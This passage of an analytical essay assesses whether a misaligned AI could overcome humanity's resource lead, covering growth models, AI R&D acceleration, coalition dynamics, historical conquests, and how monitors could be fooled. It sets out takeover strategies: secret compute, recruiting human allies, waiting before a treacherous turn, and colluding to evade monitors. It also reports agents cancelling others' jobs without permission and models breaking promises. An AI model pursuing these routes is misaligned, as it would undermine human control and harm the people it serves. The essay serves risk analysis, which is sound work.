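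The choice of function matters too. Economists had usually assumed that success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so that 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. In an earlier note (1989), Hirshleifer argued that it might depend on the difference instead, so that 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 101 against 100. Under that rule, a side that is hopelessly behind may do best to put its resources into production instead of fighting, much as an AI would if it made itself useful while it waited.

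Nobody has measured m for a conflict between people and AI, and it would probably vary with the kind of contest. The tests on the Zero Energy network suggest that hacking can be very decisive, since the success rate went from zero to 100% between two generations of models. Attempts to change public opinion look much less decisive.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People usually imagine this domination as military. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, asks whether the country leading in AI could reach the same position peacefully, through economic growth alone. Forethought calls its analysis speculative and leaves out the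 possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Countries that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same shares of the world economy forever. Forethought expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all human work. Output would then pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. Its illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, so the larger economy grows faster. Imagine two blocs with 60% and 40% of world output, the first growing at 3% a year and the second at 2%. The first bloc's share rises to 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. A few months later the equation gives it infinite output, so the equation can only describe what happens before growth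 runs into physical limits.

Trade makes this harder for any single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies already have more than half, and Forethought thinks the United States might get there alone. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable gain would bring the United States to about 70%.

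No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would mean rebuilding whole industries, including the supply chain for advanced chips, which is spread across many countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still be ahead afterwards. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would make up the loss quickly, and it might win favourable terms of trade just by threatening a break.

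Forethought takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century, largely by adopting existing technology. Countries can buy a robot and take it apart, and developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one. The United States would also have commercial reasons to let its technology spread. Most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere, so American AI companies could earn the most by selling their systems to foreign manufacturers. An AI built in the United States might direct workers in German factories, and the first advanced robots would then be in Germany.

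To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, and so might an alliance determined to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

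Members of an alliance could also turn on each other. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Someone who expected this might prefer that nobody try to outgrow the others. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold such an alliance together, and a single country would have a government to stop part of it from breaking away.

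A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was ahead for a few decades might claim most of the rest. Other countries could copy its technology later but would find the best resources taken.

Forethought's reasoning implies that a lone AI would start at a disadvantage. If all of humanity traded together and had 99% of the resources, accelerating growth would favour humanity. An AI with the other 1% would pull ahead under the same equation only if its k were more than 99 times humanity's. An AI would have better prospects inside a leading country or company, whose resources it might later control.

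Forethought also imagines a single company that has a monopoly on the best AI and uses it to acquire $1 trillion worth of machines that can build copies of themselves. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company's machines doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought bets against monthly doubling, though it later added that the company's chances improve if AI software has already improved very rapidly.

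### How fast leads are spreading now

Recent evidence on copying is mixed. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than they have for any other transformative technology. Others can soon afford whatever the leading developers can do. Trade data also suggest that people smuggled $3 billion worth of AI chips into China through Malaysia, despite American export controls.

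Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Until recently, only a few companies' models could do this, which suggests that the delay before others copy a new ability is short.

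But ideas and programs spread more easily than hardware. According to the same account, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This puts the United States past Forethought's 50% threshold in one important input, although computing power is only a small part of the world economy.

The delay could also grow if AI systems did all the research inside a company, because fewer people would know its secrets and be able to sell them or take them to a competitor.

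### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth may already be accelerating in AI research, where better models help people build better models. METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, staff and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has been improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

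The public version of that estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

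The earlier pace was already fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic is now improving its models at three to four times the industry's normal pace before April 2024.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Models improve partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they find better methods. If compute contributed 40% of the earlier progress and did not speed up, then methods would have to go from contributing 60 to 160 for the total to double, which is about 2.7 times as fast. (Cotra puts the figure at 2 to 3 times.)

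Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Without extra computing power, researchers would have to do four times as much work to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times as much to make them three times as fast. They would also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that it would currently take about ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

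AI has already made researchers much more productive, but a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, because computing power and the supply of easy ideas hold it back. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI helps researchers find another 8%, which helps them find another 6.4%, and so on. The improvements keep shrinking, and their total levels off at about 50%. If each improvement led to one at least as large, the total would keep growing.

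The effect of better models on the discovery of new methods is the most uncertain part of this feedback, according to METR's (2026) note on a paper that two of its researchers wrote with economists. The acceleration could end if data, computing power or experiments ran short, or if AI was good at research but little else. The researchers found no overwhelming evidence for any of these limits and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

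The Anthropic assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is less reassuring, or less alarming, than it could be, because the company also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.)

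METR's estimate helps estimate the growth rate in the copying example and the feedback strength k in Forethought's equation, but only for skill. It suggests that s, the gap in skill between AI and people, could widen faster than many had expected. It doesn't show that any AI is gaining resources of its own. It compares Anthropic with its own past, so it is weak evidence on whether the company is improving faster than its competitors, which may be speeding up for the same reasons.

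### Chips and electricity

Sales of AI computing power are still growing very fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

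One company's use of computing power can grow faster than the world's supply, but only for a while. Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising about fourfold a year, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It was $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a company had a tenth of the world's supply and quadrupled its use every year while the supply grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need the entire supply within five years. It would also have to outbid everyone else, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

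Data centres' electricity use is growing more slowly still. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little more than twice as much as in 2024, or growth of about 15% a year. The agency warned that slow grid connections and shortages of equipment such as transformers could delay projects.

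These figures help us estimate how fast resources can grow, and so how quickly R, humanity's lead, could shrink. If the party that started with 1% could grow by only 15% a year instead of 30%, it would reach parity in about 42 years instead of 20, giving the others much longer to copy its methods or stop it.

Limits on electricity don't limit AI's abilities to the same degree, because each new generation of chips gets more work out of the same power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. An AI could therefore become much more capable on a fixed supply of electricity. If it needed its own factories and machines, better chips would help less, and it would have to build new power stations or get electricity that people were already using, which some of them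 might willingly sell.

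## Does humanity act as one player?

A chess player with an extra queen decides alone where to move it. Humanity's extra resources belong to about 200 governments, millions of companies and billions of people, many of whom distrust one another. A contest between an AI and humanity might therefore have many sides, and a lead in resources has different effects when there are more than two sides.

When a contest has more than two sides, some of them can form a coalition, agreeing to act together. Balancing is when weaker sides join against the strongest. Kingmaking is when a side that cannot win decides which of the others does. Suppose an AI has 15 units of strength, humanity has 85, and the stronger coalition always wins. The AI would lose to a united humanity. If humanity split into rival blocs of 45 and 40, the AI would still lose to either bloc alone, but whichever bloc it joined would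 win, so it could ask for something in return.

### The three-way duel

Game theorists study balancing with the truel, a duel between three people. Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* gives an example in which A hits one time in three, B hits two times in three, and C never misses. They take turns firing in that order until only one is alive. Each wants to be the survivor, and anyone may miss on purpose.

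B and C are each other's most dangerous opponents, so they aim at each other. A does best to fire the first shot into the air and let them fight. What happens next depends on B's shot at C:

- **B hits C (two times in three).** A now has a duel with B and shoots first. Let x be A's chance of winning it. A wins immediately with probability 1/3. Both miss with probability 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, and then the duel starts again. So x = 1/3 + (2/9)x, which gives x = 3/7.
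- **B misses C (one time in three).** C kills B, and A has a single shot at C, which hits with probability 1/3. If A misses, C wins.

A's chance of survival is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 25/63. B's is 2/3 × 4/7, or 24/63, and C's is 1/3 × 2/3, or 14/63. The weaker the shooter, the higher the chance of survival. If A aimed the first shot at C, A's chance would fall from about 40% to 31%, because a hit would leave A alone with B, and B would shoot next. Aiming first at B would lower A's chance to 26%.

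C does badly because B knows how good C is. The same game, with the same order of firing, can turn out very differently when that knowledge is missing:

| What the players know | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who the best shot is | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Nobody knows, so each picks a target at random | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| A and B think C is harmless, and C misses on purpose until one of them is dead | 0% | 0% | 100% |

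In the last case, A and B shoot at each other until one of them is dead. C has the next shot and kills the survivor. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn with two victims, and C has to kill only one of them.

The order of firing matters too. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, analyse a version in which the next shooter is chosen at random each time. If everyone aims at the strongest opponent, their formulas give C a 37.5% chance of winning, B 33% and A 29%. With random targets, C would have 50%. Being the target of both opponents reduces C's chance by a quarter in this version, but C is still the most likely to win. So uniting against the strongest party helps the others but doesn't guarantee that the strongest will lose.

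### Do weaker states unite?

Many political scientists have thought that states behave like the players who know who the best shot is. In their view, no state dominates its neighbours for long, because the others unite against any that threatens to. Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues looked at other times and places in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007).

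Their eight case studies also appear in a companion book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). They cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. A dominant power emerged in most of these regions. Assyria conquered much of the Middle East, Magadha most of India, and Rome the whole Mediterranean. In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. Those rivals had formed several alliances against Qin, but it kept breaking them up by offering members separate deals. The Greeks did repel Persia, although many Greek cities stayed neutral or sided with Persia.

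Kaufman and colleagues conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about balancing "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". Eight studies of very different societies are enough to reject the idea that the weak reliably unite against the strong, but they can't give us a probability that people would unite against an AI. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a reviewer of four books on the subject also thought the stronger versions of the theory could not survive, though a weak version might.

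One reason balancing fails is that everyone would rather someone else did it. Suppose ten countries would each lose 10 units if an AI won, and any three of them could stop it by spending 6 units each. Three countries would spend 18 units in total to save 100, but each country does best if three others act, and if all ten wait for the others, the AI wins.

Countries may also not feel threatened by the strongest party. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* argues that European states united against strong land powers, but that states have not generally united against the leading sea power, because sea powers care more about access to markets than taking territory. An AI that grew by selling useful services would look more like a trading power than an invading army, and its customers might prefer to keep trading with it even as it became the strongest party.

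### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined if it could use some people against others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made this argument in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and overthrew the Aztec Empire within three years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers.

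All three took advantage of divisions among the local people. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined Cortés, and Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a civil war. According to Kokotajlo, local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, so the whole army was fifty times as large as the Spanish force. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources gained allies in the same proportion, its side would have half of the world's resources.

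In truel terms, the Tlaxcalans aimed at the Aztecs, the strongest opponent they knew of. By siding with Spain to counter Aztec power, they helped Spain dominate both peoples.

Historians have several objections to the idea that a few brilliant Europeans conquered empires, including the role of disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed much of its population, including the new emperor. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor whose death led to the civil war. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, so small forces could succeed without it. That is a fair answer, but Afonso took ports rather than the large inland states, so his conquest is the least impressive of the three.

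Another objection is that if 98% of the soldiers were local, we could equally say that the Tlaxcalans won a Mexican war with Spanish help. They had their own reasons for fighting and could have destroyed Cortés's force early on. This weakens the claim that Cortés won by superior skill, but it doesn't reassure anyone worried about AI, because Spain ruled afterwards, and that is the outcome that matters for the handicap argument.

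Hindsight makes the conquests look easier to repeat than they were. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. A fair estimate of a small force's chances has to count such failures. The surviving accounts are also biased. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war, and they had strong reasons to exaggerate their own part in it.

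Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The cases show that a newcomer does not always need more power than everyone else combined. But they give little idea of how often a newcomer with less power would succeed, or whether an AI could recruit whole countries as Cortés did.

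### Games with seven players

The board game Diplomacy tests the ability to recruit and betray allies. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate and then reveal their troop movements simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that negotiated in ordinary English. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league, and Meta reported that it averaged about 26% of the points per game, while its opponents averaged about 12%. Seven equally good players would average about 14% each. Cicero was clearly better than most of the people it played, but the other six players in a game still won about three quarters of the points. Its opponents didn't know that it was a program. If they had known which player was the strongest, they could have united against it.

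Meta also built Diplodocus, for a version of the game in which players can't send messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus relied mainly on fleets when playing Germany, a power traditionally played with armies. A human player who learned from Diplodocus now tries to form alliances from the start, but still avoids its full German opening because that opening means relying completely on one ally.

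General-purpose language models have had more trouble. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, one of the better planners, held much less territory when the players could negotiate than when they couldn't, but DeepSeek-R1 lost little or nothing. Most models, including o1, kept to simple patterns of communication after a betrayal or a new alliance instead of changing their plans.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the model Kimi-K2, playing France, ordered a weaker model playing Italy to pull back its armies or face invasion. Italy complied, and France invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 gave in to similar demands from OpenAI's o3, which then eliminated Kimi-K2. These two games are hand-picked, but they show how a weaker party can lose by conceding to a stronger one and trusting its promises.

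All these models are now far behind the best, so we can learn little from their mistakes about what a current model could do. Newer models can be more persuasive than experts in a short text conversation, but in those experiments each conversation was with one person, who had no allies to consult and no reason to fear betrayal.

### A rogue AI at the crisis meeting

RAND ran its rogue-AI exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, who included current and former American officials, played the president's advisers. At first, they learned only that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening worldwide. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were taking over factories.

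The participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. The government could hardly do both. An AI that left misleading evidence might therefore turn its two strongest opponents against each other. To avoid relying on a guess, participants looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might control.

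All four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, once they knew that an AI was responsible. They saw that this would be hard to arrange in a few days, and suggested setting up a private channel with China beforehand. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they needed to talk to anyone. Other participants worried that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis.

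Participants also had trouble coordinating within their own country. The government would need private companies to shut down their machines and share information about their networks. In two groups, participants couldn't agree on what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

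The exercises show that a group of experienced officials would look for allies against a rogue AI. They don't show whether the officials would find any, because everyone played for the American side and nobody had to persuade a real Chinese government that the attack wasn't American. Exercises in Europe suggest that cooperation would be difficult. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, and that governments depended on whatever the AI's developer chose to tell them.

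### Rivalry between AIs

The AIs might be divided as well. Titotal has argued that in a world with many misaligned AIs, each one would threaten all the others as well as humanity. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips can't share it with one whose goal is to fill it with pencils. Even two versions of the same program could be enemies if a developer had changed the second one's goal slightly.

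In titotal's simple model, an AI must first defeat humanity, which it can do with probability P, and then defeat its rivals. If there are N equally strong AIs, including itself, its overall chance is P/N. If P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by 50% a year, the AI should wait about six and a half years. By then it would be certain to beat humanity, and its overall chance would be nearly 7%. If instead P grows by 50% a year and N doubles, the overall chance would fall to about 0.2% after six years, so the AI should attack at once, even though its chance is only 1%.

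Weak AIs that expect stronger rivals would therefore have the most reason to attack early. Titotal expects a world like this to produce many failed attacks, which would warn people long before a serious one. But an AI could also gain time by sabotaging other developers or by provoking a rival into a limited attack that frightened people into slowing AI development.

The AIs could instead work together until they had defeated humanity. Titotal doubts that such a pact would last, because each member would expect the others to betray it. The reasoning uses a prisoner's dilemma with these invented payoffs for each AI:

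| | The other AI waits | The other AI attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| This AI waits | 50 | 10 |
| This AI attacks first | 51 | 20 |

Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 instead of 50. But betraying an AI that waits yields only slightly more than waiting, 51 instead of 50. If attacking carried even a 2% risk that the attacker would be exposed to people and lose everything, waiting would be at least as good, provided the other AI also waited. The two AIs could therefore keep their pact for as long as people remained dangerous to them both.

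Titotal also suggests that if one AI came close to victory, the others would join with humanity to stop it. This is balancing again, and the historical evidence counts against relying on it. The other AIs would have to notice the leader in time and refuse any separate deal it offered. A leader might also have very little time to act. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a company with a misaligned AI is only a month ahead of its two strongest competitors.

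The whole argument depends on AIs being single-minded and wanting incompatible things, which titotal assumes only for the sake of argument. AIs with more modest goals could divide what they won. Thousands of copies of one model might share the same goal and have no reason to fight each other.

### Can copies of a model work as a team?

AI agents that share a model don't necessarily work well together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both.

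The teams put saving money ahead of patients more than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

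Each programmer worked on its own part, and no agent took responsibility for the whole program. The teams therefore less often tested the finished program or noticed that it was missing cases, and when they did notice, they less often fixed it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of it on the news task. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to enforce them.

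*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. In one setting, agents ran jobs for four to sixteen researchers on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't.

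Larger groups were more passive. In groups of four, 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something during the task, but in groups of sixteen only 25% did. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Separate agents also did worse in the other three settings that Paliskara and colleagues tested, but clear procedures or a leader usually helped.

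Neither study asked the agents to deceive or overthrow anyone, so we can't tell from them how well AIs would collude. The results do suggest that a group of copies is less likely to act as one player automatically. But the remedies were easy to apply, and hostile AIs could use them too. An AI that took charge of its copies and gave them a common plan might coordinate them in minutes, while governments could need months to agree on one.

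### AIs on humanity's side

As titotal suggested, people could use AIs that they control against a hostile AI, for example to watch networks, check computer code and predict what the hostile AI would do next. This would reduce s, the gap in skill, and add to humanity's lead in resources if most of the world's computers ran AIs on its side.

How much these allies help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose five AI monitors each have an even chance of noticing a hostile plan. If their failures are independent, the plan gets past all five only about 3% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, it gets past them half the time, as it would with a single monitor. If they share the hostile AI's aims, the plan always gets past them.

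Using models from several developers should make shared blind spots and shared aims less likely. The different habits of the GPT, Qwen and Claude agents suggest that models from different developers vary in ways that matter. But developers train on much of the same text, and some train on the outputs of other developers' models, so the models' failures won't be fully independent. People could also make collusion harder by limiting private messages between AIs and rewarding an AI for exposing another's plans, although a reward might encourage false accusations.

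Copies of one model seem more likely to collude than models with different aims, which seem more likely to compete. The number of separate models may then matter more than the number of running copies. For example, if three companies' models did most of the world's work, a million AI agents might act as only three players.

Rivalry between AIs would probably be better for people than collusion, because it gives the AIs reasons to expose one another and to act before they are ready. But people could still lose to whichever AI won. In the truel, A survives most often only because A gets the first shot at whoever wins the fight between the other two. Humanity would need a similar advantage, such as control of the electricity that every AI depends on, and would have to keep it while the AIs fought.

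## Can humanity's resources be lost, copied or handed over?

In chess, a captured piece is out of the game. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a player can later put a captured piece back on the board as their own. Under that rule, titotal's plan of trading pieces at queen odds would have gained nothing, because each even trade would leave the totals at 39 points to 30. Blunders would also do more damage. A player who lost a rook for nothing would go from leading 39 to 30 to trailing 34 to 35, whereas in chess they would still lead 34 to 30.

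Humanity's resources are more like shogi pieces. An AI could rent a computer, steal a password or persuade an employee to help it. It could copy a design and leave the owner with the original. People could also let it run something that they still legally owned. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources and an AI with 1. The effect on their lead depends on what happens to the units they lose:

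| What happens to ten of people's units | People can use | The AI can use | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI destroys them | 89 | 1 | 89 to 1 |
| The AI takes them over | 89 | 11 | about 8 to 1 |
| The AI copies them | 99 | 11 | 9 to 1 |
| People delegate them to the AI and can't get them back | 89 | 11 | about 8 to 1 |
| People delegate them to the AI and later take them back | 99 | 1 | 99 to 1 |

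Destroying part of humanity's resources hardly changes its lead over the AI, but transferring the same amount to the AI removes more than nine tenths of that lead. An AI that started with very little would therefore gain far more by winning resources over than by attacking them.

### An inventory

| Resource | Who controls it now | Does an AI need it? | How it could change hands |
|---|---|---|---|
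| People | Themselves, their employers and their governments | Yes, until machines can maintain power stations and make chips | Wages, persuasion, threats or deception |
| Electricity | Utilities, governments and the owners of data centres | Yes, at every moment | Purchase, private generators or control of the grid's software |
| Chips | Mostly large technology companies and their customers | Yes, at every moment | Rental, smuggling or hacking |
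| Factories | Companies in many countries | Yes, to replace worn-out hardware | Orders placed as a customer, a job as manager, or purchase |
| Weapons | Mostly governments | Only to fight or to deter an attack | Delegation, hacking or a deal with a government |
| Legal authority | Legislatures, courts, officials and company boards | No, but it would protect an AI's property | Delegation, new legal rights or a human who signs on the AI's behalf |
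| Knowledge | Everyone, though companies and governments keep some of it secret | Yes | Copying, or learning on the job |

People's most immediate hold over an AI is their control of the electricity and chips it needs to run. Bogaart and colleagues found that most of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States, so control over chips is also concentrated. A hidden AI could try to rent chips, but it would have to compete with other customers. Sevilla expects that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. The more a hidden AI had to pay for chips, the more money it would need to earn or steal unnoticed.

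Weapons are harder to buy, and armed forces guard them. AI is more likely to gain control of them as soldiers let software make more and more of the decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how human control could shrink in steps so small that nobody would notice until it was gone. It suggests measuring that control repeatedly, so that people could spot a trend before the worst effects occurred.

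Legal authority is the easiest resource to transfer. An official who signs whatever an AI recommends still holds the office, but the AI makes the decisions. Authority also gives its holder control over the other resources on the list, since a judge can freeze a bank account and a minister can order a power station to shut down. An AI that gained authority over the electricity supply could control the generators without owning them.

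### What one clever person can do alone

Intelligence would not give an AI these resources automatically. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, disputes the common claim that humans dominate other species because of each human's intelligence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from what other people discovered, built and wrote down, and from the banks, shops and networks that let strangers work together.

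Grace draws the same lesson from the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the first nuclear weapons. It took that long even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, joined the project. To judge whether an AI slightly smarter than one person could invent better weapons by itself, we should compare it with a hundred thousand people rather than with an individual.

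This supports the handicap argument, since the AI would start without the institutions that make people powerful. But an AI can get much of humanity's knowledge by reading, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Some knowledge is harder to get because nobody has written it down. Even so, an AI that gained control of a factory could use the work of the engineers who designed it, just as an owner can without being able to explain how the factory works.

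The rest of Bob's power depends on how other people treat him. They accept his money, honour his contracts and may give him a job, but they could refuse to do the same for an AI. Grace also notes that an AI might not be paid for its work. The proceeds would then go to its owners, and it would accumulate nothing. It could still gain some influence while working, for example by writing advertisements that also served its own aims. In one future she imagines, AI systems have no property or votes but are very persuasive, and there is a constant risk that people will see the systems as an oppressed minority and willingly hand them power.

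### Several hundred million workers

Copies of an AI could form their own society, which would answer part of Grace's objection. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. His essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes for the sake of argument that they would want to.

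Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 a second. The calculations used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. Three hundred million is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

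Karnofsky's example was set around 2036, but the hardware for a workforce of that size may exist much sooner. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, given the projected supply of the fast memory that limits production. They then multiply by the number of agents, or continuously running sessions of a model, that each chip can run. These chips could run about 33 to 167 million agents using today's best models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they could do as many hours of work as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

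In November 2026, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents was growing 4.6-fold a year. If it kept growing at that pace after 2027, agents using the best models could match the working hours of five billion people, roughly everyone of working age, between early 2029 and early 2030. Growth will probably slow. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of raw computing power are growing, agents would reach that level between early 2030 and late 2031. Construction delays could push all these dates back.

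AI systems that work as many hours as people may not match their abilities, as Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work showed. Not all of these hours would serve a hostile purpose, either. Grace points out that the danger depends on how much of the new labour goes towards the AI systems' own goals, and how much of that goes towards taking power. But a small share could be enough. If one in a thousand of 100 million agents worked on a secret project, it would have as many workers as the Manhattan Project. Those agents would still have to coordinate without the other agents or their owners noticing.

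Karnofsky agrees that AI systems would have a harder time because people own the hardware and supply the power, and so could switch them off, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. The systems could recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them, and renting a server doesn't require anyone to appear in person. Or they could pretend to work for a company while using its computers for themselves. People might also hesitate to act against property that legally belonged to other people, especially if they weren't sure how serious the threat was.

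Those are plausible ways to protect some computers, but the first protected computers would have to be set up in secret, while people could still shut everything down. The objection also exposes a weakness in using the 300 million copies as a measure of the AI's strength. The copies run because their owners find them useful, and as long as they do what their owners want, they add to humanity's resources. Karnofsky's calculation therefore shows how many copies could turn against humanity, but he assumes that they would do so and work together.

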